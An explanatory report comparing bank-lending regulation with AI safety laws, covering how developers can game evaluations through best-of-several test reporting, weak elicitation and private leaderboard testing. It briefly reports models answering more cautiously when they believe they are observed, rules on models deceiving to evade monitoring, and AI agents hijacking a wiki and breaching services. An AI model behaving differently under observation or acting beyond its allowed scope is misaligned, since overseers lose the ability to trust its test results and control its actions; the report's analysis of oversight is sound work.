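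California also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Without the exception for tests, developers would have to report every successful experiment, which might discourage them from running them. The exception also gives developers a reason to argue over whether an incident happened during a test or in ordinary use.

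### Three disputed model releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already done safety testing, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, before general availability, and added more detail later that month.

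In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of breaking a pledge it had made in Seoul in 2024 to be open about the safety of its most advanced models. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks. The pledge was voluntary, so no regulator ruled on the dispute. Doshi's explanation that the model was experimental is reasonable for a limited trial, but Google had opened the model to the public, and the label did not change its risks.

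California's law would make that label less useful today, because a developer must publish its transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, whatever it calls the release.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, its name for a similar safety document. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get one. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, later said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it, was no more intelligent than o3, and matched the older GPT-4o on standard safety tests. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published some of its test results on a new web page, but it never issued a separate card.

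This argument had substance, because a model weaker than one already on the market is less likely to create a new catastrophic danger, but it is less convincing for other risks. The researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o after he had trained both on insecure code. A system card might not have included that test, but it would have given outsiders more to compare his result with.

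OpenAI was using "frontier" to mean its most capable models. California now defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, so a model can qualify even if its developer already sells a more capable one. OpenAI has not published that amount for GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have qualified.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is different because California's law was in force when OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. If so, OpenAI may have broken its legal duty to follow its published framework.

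OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI said its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

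Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding for or against OpenAI appears to have become public by early December 2026.

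OpenAI's position is that it complied without having to add extra safeguards, while its critics say it narrowed the rule after building a model that the rule covered. In India the central bank defines a farm loan, but OpenAI wrote both the rule and the clarification. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish and justify the change, but it might avoid even that step by calling the change a "clarification".

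### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City leaves employers to decide for themselves whether its rule on hiring software covers them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen applicants have had to have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

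New York City's Local Law 144 covers an automated hiring tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it override other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, one could need an audit while the other avoids it by telling its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several, an instruction that outsiders can't see.

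Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers called the lack of a posted audit at the other 373 employers "null compliance", because it is not evidence of a violation. Some of these employers presumably used no such software or used it in ways the law does not cover, and others may have ignored the law.

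Nearly all the posted audits also showed ratios above 0.8. The ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often, so if the software selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat anything lower as a warning sign. The software may have been mostly fair by this measure, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

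In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city agency had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right place.

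Applicants often don't know that software has rejected them, so few could be expected to complain. The comptroller's result suggests that the number of audits was low at least partly because some employers were breaking the law, rather than because it didn't apply to them, though closer inspection may reduce the number of "potential" cases. State regulators of AI models have only a handful of large developers to watch, which makes their job easier in one respect, but they would still need training records to check a company's claim that its model falls below the threshold.

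### General progress as safety progress

Researchers can also relabel ordinary improvements in AI as improvements in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this "safetywashing" and asked whether scores on popular safety benchmarks would improve anyway as models became more capable.

Researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. If the most capable models also score highest on a safety benchmark, a developer can raise its safety score just by building a more capable model.

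Several well-known benchmarks showed this pattern, including TruthfulQA. It asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, so a model that knows more tends to do better. But scores on some bias tests had little connection with capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were generally less safe.

A safety improvement can be valuable even if it is closely tied to capability. A model that gives fewer false medical answers is safer for patients, whatever caused the change. But if the company would have trained the stronger model anyway, the higher score is not evidence of extra work on safety, just as a farm loan that a bank would have made without the quota is not evidence of extra lending to farmers.

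Ren and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. It first establishes what a model treats as true without pressure, then gives the model a reason to say otherwise, so a model that is merely mistaken does not count as dishonest. Larger models were more accurate but not generally more honest, so a company could not expect to improve its score just by scaling up.

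The state AI laws give a developer no direct credit for a rising benchmark score, which limits the legal value of safetywashing, but the score can still make a transparency report look better. California does not require developers to separate how much of an improvement came from safety work and how much came from a more capable model. A developer could report that its new model refuses more dangerous requests than the last one, even though it also gives better help to anyone who gets past the refusals.

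## Preparing for the measurement: year-end loans and pre-release evaluations

A bank can also make genuine loans to farmers but hold them only while the regulator is counting. If the central bank measures each bank's farm lending on 31 March, a bank that is ₹20 billion short of its quota all year can make ₹20 billion of short-term farm loans in the last week of March and not renew them when they fall due in April. Every loan is correctly labelled, but farmers have the money for a week instead of a year.

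This would be a cheap way to comply. The hypothetical bank described earlier loses 6% a year on farm loans, so holding them for one week would cost it about 0.12% of their value, compared with 1% for relabelling and 3% for the penalty.

### India's quarterly average

Until 2016 the Reserve Bank of India judged banks on their position in March alone. It now averages their positions at the end of June, September, December and March. The Reserve Bank says it checks every quarter to ensure a "continuous flow of credit". This suggests that officials worried about banks bunching their loans at the year-end, but it does not show how much they did so. Farm borrowing is also seasonal, so a rise in lending every March would be weak evidence of bunching by itself.

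The Reserve Bank illustrates the calculation with two sets of figures. The table shows them as two banks, with each bank's surplus or shortfall in billions of rupees.

| Quarter ending | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| June | −110.5 | −1.5 |
| September | +23.1 | +28.2 |
| December | +7.8 | +105.1 |
| March | −2.9 | −40.1 |
| Average | −20.6 | +22.9 |

Each quarterly figure is the bank's priority lending, adjusted for the extra or reduced weight of loans in certain districts, minus its target. In June the first bank had 3,169.4 in priority loans, plus an adjustment of 16.3, against a target of 3,296.2, so it was 110.5 short.

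A check in March alone would have shown the first bank almost on target and the second ₹40.1 billion short. With averaging, the first bank must make low-interest deposits because of its shortfall in June, while the second has met its overall target because it lent so much in the autumn.

Averaging also makes a last-minute burst of lending less useful. If the bank that is ₹20 billion short adds ₹20 billion of loans for the last week of March, its average shortfall falls only to ₹15 billion. To close the gap, it would need to add ₹80 billion that week, or ₹20 billion for one week at the end of each quarter. At the hypothetical bank's 6%, the quarterly option would cost about 0.46% of the ₹20 billion over the year, far less than the 2.55% that an Indian bank loses on a small shortfall.

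Few farmers want a loan for a week, so a bank would need some other short-term asset that counts toward the quota, such as a temporary share in another bank's loans. Using a daily average would remove most of the remaining advantage, but it would require much more reporting.

The quarterly average also rewards banks for buying the tradable certificates well before the year-end. A bank that buys ₹1 billion of them on 15 July adds ₹750 million to its average for the year, compared with only ₹250 million if it buys on 30 March.

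### Lending around American examinations

American regulators examine each bank's record under the Community Reinvestment Act every few years, and a bank usually knows roughly when its next examination is due. Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues (2012), in *Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?*, looked for a change in mortgage lending around these dates. They compared banks under examination with other banks lending in the same census tract, a small neighbourhood unit, in the same month. Both groups faced the same local housing market, so a difference between them was more likely to come from the examination.

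In the six quarters around an examination, examined banks lent about 5% more per quarter, and the loans they made in those quarters defaulted about 15% more often. The pattern was stronger in the neighbourhoods the Act favours, and large banks accounted for most of it.

These two numbers imply that the extra loans were very risky. Suppose a bank normally makes 1,000 loans a quarter and 40 of them default. Around an examination it makes 1,050, and 4.6% of them, or about 48, default. If its usual loans were as safe as ever, the 8 or so extra defaults all came from the 50 extra loans, which defaulted at a rate of roughly 17%, against the usual 4%. The ratio of about four to one holds whatever the normal default rate is. The bank may instead have relaxed its standards for everyone, in which case the extra loans need not have been so much worse than the rest.

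The comparison banks were also subject to the Act and had examinations of their own coming, so the study measures only the effect of an examination being close, a narrower question than the one in its title. Examiners judge loans that a bank has already made, so lending in the quarters after an examination cannot improve that rating. If lending stayed high in those quarters, there must be another reason. Perhaps the bank was preparing for its next examination, or perhaps it was expanding anyway. Comparing banks within a neighbourhood does not rule out that the bank was expanding.

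Agarwal and colleagues also found that the effects were strongest when the market for private mortgage securities was booming. Banks could then sell risky loans easily, so an examination may have mattered most when loose lending cost them little. The study is reasonable evidence that banks respond to the timing of an examination, but weaker evidence about how much the Act increased lending overall, because banks may have simply made some of the extra loans a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

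### What AI laws require of an evaluation

An AI developer's most important date is the day it releases a model. A developer could tighten a model's safeguards for the tests before release, then loosen them a month later when customers complain that it refuses harmless requests. Its published report would then describe a safer product than the one people were using. The incentives make this possible, but no developer is known to have done it on purpose.

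The three state laws do little to prevent it because they require a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, as BillTrack50 describes in its summary of the Illinois law. The table compares the state laws with the EU's code of practice.

| | State laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The developer | The developer, but the tests must be at least state of the art |
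| Which version they cover | Left to the developer's framework | The most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use |
| How hard testers must try | Left to the developer's framework | At least as hard as the people likely to misuse the model |
| When to test again | A new report for each new or substantially modified model | Before a deliberate change that materially affects the risk reaches customers; usually every six months for the most capable models |

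Developers also have a lot of choice in how they test models under the EU code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists methods such as question sets, attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people, but does not prescribe any of them. It does require some open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody predicted. In most cases, outside evaluators must also run tests.

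The code's detailed testing rules, also in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, emphasize *elicitation*, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A model that fails a task when someone simply asks may succeed with more computing time, better instructions, access to software tools or some extra training. A developer that wants a low danger score can therefore get one by putting little effort into elicitation. To prevent this, the code requires testers to match the skill of likely misusers and to give the model the tools it will have in ordinary use.

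A thorough evaluation takes time, and the code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. If those four weeks delayed the release, they would cost the developer about $77 million in revenue, at the $19 million a week in the earlier example.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with the code's standard. The practices it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyberattack tests, and weapons tests that count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five, so a developer that reported only the single-attempt figure would understate what a patient attacker could do.

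If further training or better tools materially undermine a developer's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the code requires a new full assessment before customers get the change. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the report if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. To use the last exception, the developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick capability tests, apart from minor differences, so it benefits from a low score here too.

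### Reporting the best of several tests

Test results are noisy. The same model can score differently because of the questions chosen, the wording of the instructions or the randomness in its answers. If a developer runs N tests and reports only the best, the expected result is

μ + σ × m(N)

where μ is the model's true score, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and m(N) is the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. m(1) is zero and m(10) is about 1.54, so the reported score rises with N although the model stays the same.

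Suppose a model's true score on a safety test is 70, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the developer's framework requires 75 before release.

| Tests run | Expected best score | Chance that the best reaches 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 5% |
| 2 | 71.7 | 9% |
| 5 | 73.5 | 22% |
| 10 | 74.6 | 39% |
| 20 | 75.6 | 62% |

With 20 tests, an unsafe model is more likely to pass than to fail. Even a developer that doesn't intend to cheat may keep retesting until the model passes, because its engineers fix what they take to be a fault in the test after each failure and stop looking for faults after a pass. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score suits the developer, so the same process biases the result downward. The lowest of ten results from a model with a true score of 70 would average 65.4.

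The gain is smaller if all the tests share the same error, because repeating them then adds little variety.

The EU code limits this kind of selection. A developer must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how it drew out the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer could still argue that a failed run was faulty and therefore irrelevant. The state laws require only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer has more room to leave results out, though a materially misleading summary would break the law.

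### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection involves Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by popularity. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and a high rank is valuable publicity.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller company that competes on the same leaderboard.

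They also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model as an experiment. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing many versions raised the best score much further, although the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

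The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and had little to do with the real site. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test several versions. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not separate luck from real differences between versions, and that helping a company find its best version is one purpose of a benchmark.

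Arena is right about the simulation, but overlapping margins of error do not refute the complaint about selection, because picking the highest score favors models whose error happened to be upward. If the margins in the experiment were the usual 95% intervals, the noise had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. That is more than Arena's estimate but much less than the simulation's. Further votes would then correct most of the excess. A safety test before release is not followed by new votes, so a lucky result can stay in the published report.

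Developers can also train models for a specific test. When Singh and colleagues made Arena data 70% of a model's training mixture, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

The version of Meta's Llama 4 that scored well on the site was not the one that people could download. The site's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the downloadable version to the site's tests.

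The operator has since tightened its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 made a score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, makes the score of any model that a company tested anonymously preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. A company that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Companies may still test many versions and withdraw the weaker ones without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

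No AI safety law relies on Chatbot Arena, and a model's popularity does not indicate whether it is safe. The case shows that large developers will test many versions and publish a favourable result when the rules allow it. It is not evidence that they have done the same with tests for catastrophic risk, where outsiders cannot count private runs.

### Tests that are harder to prepare for

A regulator can stop announcing the measurement date. If it checked loans on one random day a year, a bank that held extra loans for only four weeks would have an 8% chance of getting credit for them, and would have to hold them all year to be sure of it.

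The closest counterpart in the EU code is testing after release. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Developers choose the evaluators, under criteria they must publish, but do not choose the tests. They may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

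Surprise also matters because models may answer differently depending on who they think is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found in August 2026 that leading models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, though the average effect was small. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it does not think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubted that random samples of ordinary use would be enough, because they do not reveal new problems before they happen. Surprise checks would therefore have to supplement pre-release tests.

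Advance registration deals with selection more directly. Before testing, the developer would file a list of the tests, the number of runs, the model version and the pass mark, and would later have to account for every run. In the example above, a regulator who knew that the developer had run ten tests could raise the pass mark for the best score from 75 to about 78 to bring the chance of a false pass back to 5%. The EU code requires part of this. A developer must define measurable risk levels in its framework and settle the framework at least two weeks before release, but by then it may already have seen its test results.

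Averaging is simpler if the developer runs the same test several times. In the example, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.95, so a model with a true score of 70 would almost never reach 75. But averaging across different dangers would be a mistake, because a model's good score on cyberattacks doesn't offset its willingness to help with a biological weapon. An Indian bank's surplus in December, by contrast, can reasonably offset a shortfall in March, because farmers still get the credit over the year.

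Testing the version that customers use would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, but companies change their models often, and few could spend 20 business days on every small update. The EU code allows quicker, automated tests between full assessments, at points such as a set amount of extra training or wider user access. The developer proposes these points and must justify them in its framework. The AI Office would therefore need to check that they are close enough together to catch a series of small changes.

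## Reports and self-written plans in place of performance

When a regulator counts documents, a firm can comply by writing more of them. American bank examiners had this problem under the Community Reinvestment Act until 1995. They rated each bank on twelve factors, including its efforts to learn what credit local people needed, its marketing, and its directors' role in setting policy. Other factors measured results, such as where the bank made loans and which branches it had closed.

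Suppose one bank holds twenty meetings with community groups, keeps minutes of each, and makes 50 loans in poorer neighbourhoods. Another bank of the same size keeps no minutes and makes 200 such loans. An examiner who relied mainly on the files could easily give the first bank the better rating.

Banks complained that the examinations made them produce "excessive paperwork at the expense of providing loans, services, and investments", according to the Federal Register's *Community Reinvestment Act Regulations* (1995). Community groups agreed that examiners cared too much about process and added that regulators rarely punished banks that performed badly. In interviews for GAO's *Community Reinvestment Act* (1995), a report by Congress's audit agency, both sides and the regulators agreed on four problems: too much weight on documents, inconsistent examinations, poor information and unsatisfactory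 enforcement.

Bankers asked for a guarantee that a good rating would protect them from challenges when they applied to expand. Community groups opposed any such guarantee. They wanted fines, because a bank with no plans to expand or move had little to fear from a bad rating.

### The 1995 tests

President Clinton asked the agencies in July 1993 to base the examinations on performance. The agencies made two proposals, which together drew more than 13,900 letters. The first included numerical measures such as a bank's market share and its ratio of loans to deposits. Many people objected that these measures would amount to the government allocating credit, so the agencies replaced them with a broader mix of figures and examiners' judgement.

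For large banks, the final rule replaced the twelve factors with tests of lending, investment and services. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the agencies, said in a news release that the rule put "performance over process and documentation" and promised less paperwork (OCC 1995). Examiners now had to do some of the analyses that banks had previously done for them. GAO found that examiners already lacked time and that some banks gave them inaccurate data.

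The new tests counted loans but could not show which ones a bank would have made anyway. The 1994 proposal tried to address this by counting a community development loan only if it met a need "not being met by the private market". Commenters pointed out that banks are part of the private market, so any need a bank met would fail this condition. The agencies dropped the condition. For investments, they told examiners to give more weight to those that private investors do not routinely make.

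The objection to the wording was fair, but the condition had been an attempt to make banks do more than they would have done anyway. Twenty-five years later, the Congressional Research Service's *The Effectiveness of the Community Reinvestment Act* (2020) still found it difficult to separate the Act's influence on lending from banks' profit motive.

The agencies were stricter about a loan's purpose. A loan for expensive housing in a poor area does not count as community development just because the construction creates local jobs. Otherwise, a bank could claim almost any building project as community development.

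Enforcement hardly changed. Both proposals would have let the agencies penalise banks with the lowest rating, but the Justice Department advised in late 1994 that the Act did not allow it. A badly rated bank that did not want to merge, move or open branches therefore still risked little beyond bad publicity.

### The 2023 rule and the retreat from it

The agencies adopted a much longer rule in October 2023. It would have compared large banks' lending with numerical benchmarks and examined some lending far from their branches, which matters more now that people borrow online. A Texas court blocked the rule in March 2024, and in July 2025 all three agencies proposed returning to the 1995 rules.

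Two of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, have since changed course and on 31 July 2026 asked the court to cancel the 2023 rule as it applies to them, according to Orrick's *FDIC, OCC propose CRA reforms following vacatur motion on 2023 rule* (2026). The two agencies argued in their motion that the Act does not let them assess retail lending outside the areas where a bank has physical facilities. The Federal Reserve did not join them, and its part of the case continues. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so examiners are still using the 1995 tests.

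The same two agencies also proposed amending the 1995 rules. They would count a bank as large only if it had more than $10 billion in assets, up from $1.649 billion, and only large banks would face all three tests. Sweet (2026), in *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend*, puts the number of such banks at 86. A bank with $5 billion in assets would still face a separate community development test, but it could earn a satisfactory overall rating on its lending alone.

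Parts of the proposal would make it easier for banks to comply cheaply. Examiners would look only at the kinds of loan that make up most of a bank's business, so a bank could neglect a smaller line, such as farm loans, without hurting its rating on the lending test. A bank could also ask in advance whether a loan or grant would count. This would help it avoid spending money on something that didn't qualify, but it would also help it find the cheapest qualifying option.

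Other parts of the proposal would bring back paperwork. According to Cooley's *OCC and FDIC Jointly Propose Changes to Community Reinvestment Act Regulations*, a large bank that gave a charity $1 million would need a written commitment about how the charity would use the money, and an attestation, supported by tax filings and budgets, that no more than $150,000 would go on overheads. These documents at least concern how the money is used. Jesse Van Tol, who leads a coalition of community groups that receives such grants, told Sweet that the changes would discourage banks from giving, particularly in rural areas.

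### Plans that AI developers write for themselves

Since 1995, American banks have also been able to write their own plans and ask examiners to judge them against those plans instead of the standard tests. A plan must contain measurable goals, and the regulator must approve it first. Few banks have chosen this option. In their 2026 proposal, the agencies said the rules seem complex and unclear, and offered to discuss draft plans before banks file them.

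A large AI developer in California must write a plan, called a frontier AI framework, but nobody in government has to approve it. The developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects and then do what it has described, but the law does not require measurable goals. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists independent assessments among the things a framework must include, which overstates the requirement. The statute requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not require it to hire any.

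The table sets out who controls and who reads the four main documents that California requires.

| Document | What the developer decides | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | Which results to summarise and in how much detail | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | How thorough the assessments are; the schedule, if reasonable | The state's emergency services office |
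| Critical safety incident report | Whether an event meets the definition | The state's emergency services office |

A developer that must follow its own plan can have a reason to write a vague one. Suppose it could promise either that outside biologists will spend at least 200 hours trying to get weapons advice from every new model before release, or that it will carry out "appropriate testing, with outside expertise where useful". A proven breach of either promise would cost it $50 million in fines and lost business.

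If it skipped the 200 hours, the state might have a 50% chance of proving a breach, for an expected cost of $25 million. If it skipped similar work under the vague promise, the chance might be only 5%, because almost any testing could be called appropriate, and the expected cost would be $2.5 million. A rushed company would therefore break the specific promise only if it gained more than $25 million, but would cut its testing under the vague one for any gain above $2.5 million. The specific promise protects the public better because a breach is easier to prove, which is also why a company might prefer not to make it.

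Larger fines do not solve this. If a proven breach cost $500 million, the two expected costs would rise to $250 million and $25 million. The company would be more careful under either plan, but it would have ten times as much to gain from choosing the vague wording. The law has to set a minimum level of detail, or somebody has to be able to reject a plan that is too vague.

### What counts against a vague plan

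California prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer from misleading people about whether it follows its framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The prohibition is most useful against factual claims. If a company reports that outside experts tested a model for 200 hours when they tested it for 20, the state can compare the claim with the records. A statement like "We take biological risks seriously" is much harder to prove false. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

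A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. This makes it awkward to weaken a safeguard just before releasing a model that would have triggered it. Unfortunately, it also gives developers another reason to avoid specific commitments. A company that has promised 200 hours of testing must explain itself if it switches to a better method that takes 80, but it would have no change to explain if it had promised only "appropriate testing".

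Employees can reveal what published documents leave out, but late amendments to California's AI law narrowed the group it protects, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law's own protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

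Vague plans widen this gap. Any employee can report a likely violation, such as the company skipping a particular test it promised to run. But when a company has promised very little, an employee may see something dangerous that breaks no rule, and only safety staff are protected if they report it.

A company may still choose to be specific. Business customers can ask for details before they buy, and a lab that tests thoroughly has a reason to say so. Staff also need precise instructions to run a safety programme, but the company can keep those in an internal manual and publish a vaguer version.

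### What the first year can show

AI companies were already publishing much of what California now requires, and a system card with the necessary information can serve as the transparency report, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The number of reports published in 2026 is therefore a poor measure of the law's effect, just as a bank's total farm lending is a poor measure of a quota's effect. The law makes a difference when a company would otherwise have skipped, delayed or shortened a report.

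Mandatory transparency also makes it harder for developers to stop doing what they already do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds some consensus between companies and governments on the broad approach, but not on key definitions and scope.

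The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, described earlier, is the clearest public test of whether a developer can be held to its own wording. OpenAI's ambiguously worded framework helped it argue that it had complied. But the case doesn't show that the law encouraged such wording, because OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, several months before California passed the law.

The case also shows how little an outsider can check. Anyone can see whether a framework covers all ten subjects and whether a report appeared on the day of release. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its report and find what looked like a missing safeguard, but it could not inspect the tests that had persuaded OpenAI the safeguard was unnecessary. The attorney general would have to demand the company's records to check those tests, or an auditor would need access to them.

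Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more basic objection that "mere transparency is insufficient". The advocacy group noted that several companies had already said their models might help people create biological threats, and had found people using them for cyberattacks. A company can disclose a danger accurately, follow a plan that tolerates it, and release the model without violating SB 53.

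### Which incidents a company has to report

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California. If there is an imminent threat to the public, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These deadlines are tight, but they apply to a narrowly defined set of incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some types of incident to those that actually cause harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

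This became important in 2026, when several AI systems caused trouble outside their companies but no known injuries. One case was a breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the three state laws required a report.

Other duties may also not apply to an internal model. California doesn't require a transparency report for a model the developer hasn't deployed. In the EU, the duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains. California's confidential summaries of internal risk may then be the only regular reports that cover an internal model. They summarise whatever assessments the developer has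 made, so they will omit any danger it missed.

OpenAI read its reporting duties broadly in at least one case, when it filed a report with the EU after AI agents hijacked a German wiki. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The EU code sets deadlines of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but it is uncertain whether the hijacking fell into either category. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

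The institute thinks legal uncertainty may explain part of this, which seems plausible. One company's mixed record is weak evidence that it avoids reporting whenever it can. But the record does show that the public can't infer the number of incidents from the number of reports, since a company may report one event but not a similar one.

California will begin publishing anonymised totals of reported incidents in 2027, and they will be easy to misread. A developer that monitors its models closely might report eight incidents while another that barely monitors reports one, yet the second may well be more dangerous. If the state treated a high total as a sign of bad management, both companies would have a reason to look less carefully and to interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as they could. A late or missing report deserves a penalty, but a company that reports promptly should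 not be worse off for having found the problem.

### When process rules make sense

Regulators cannot always demand results, even though the banks' experience might suggest that they should. Coglianese and Lazer explained this limit in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can tell a firm which technology or practice to use, set a standard for the outcome, or require the firm to plan how it will manage a risk. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning requirements are most useful when firms differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all, and when the regulator cannot easily measure the outcome.

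One of their examples is food safety. A food processor must work out where contamination could enter its production line, decide how to control it at each point, and keep records. It knows its machinery far better than an inspector does, and an inspector cannot test every item. The same rules would make much less sense for something easy to measure as the product leaves the factory, such as the weight of a packet.

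By this reasoning the 1995 banking reform was sensible, because examiners could count loans even if they couldn't tell which ones banks would have made anyway. Catastrophic risk from AI is much harder to measure. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that a developer is safe, because a developer whose models had a 1% chance of causing one each year would still look safe in 99 years out of 100. Developers also know much more than regulators about what their models can do, and the best tests change quickly. A fixed list of tests written in 2025 would miss some of the dangers that mattered in 2026.

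Some parts of AI safety can be measured, however. A regulator could count how many hours skilled testers need to break a model's safeguards, or how quickly a company notices a simulated theft of its model weights. Under the 1996 American meat rules, processors had to write safety plans, and the government also tested meat for salmonella. Requiring only plans, even for things that can be tested, would repeat the mistake that the bank agencies spent two years correcting.

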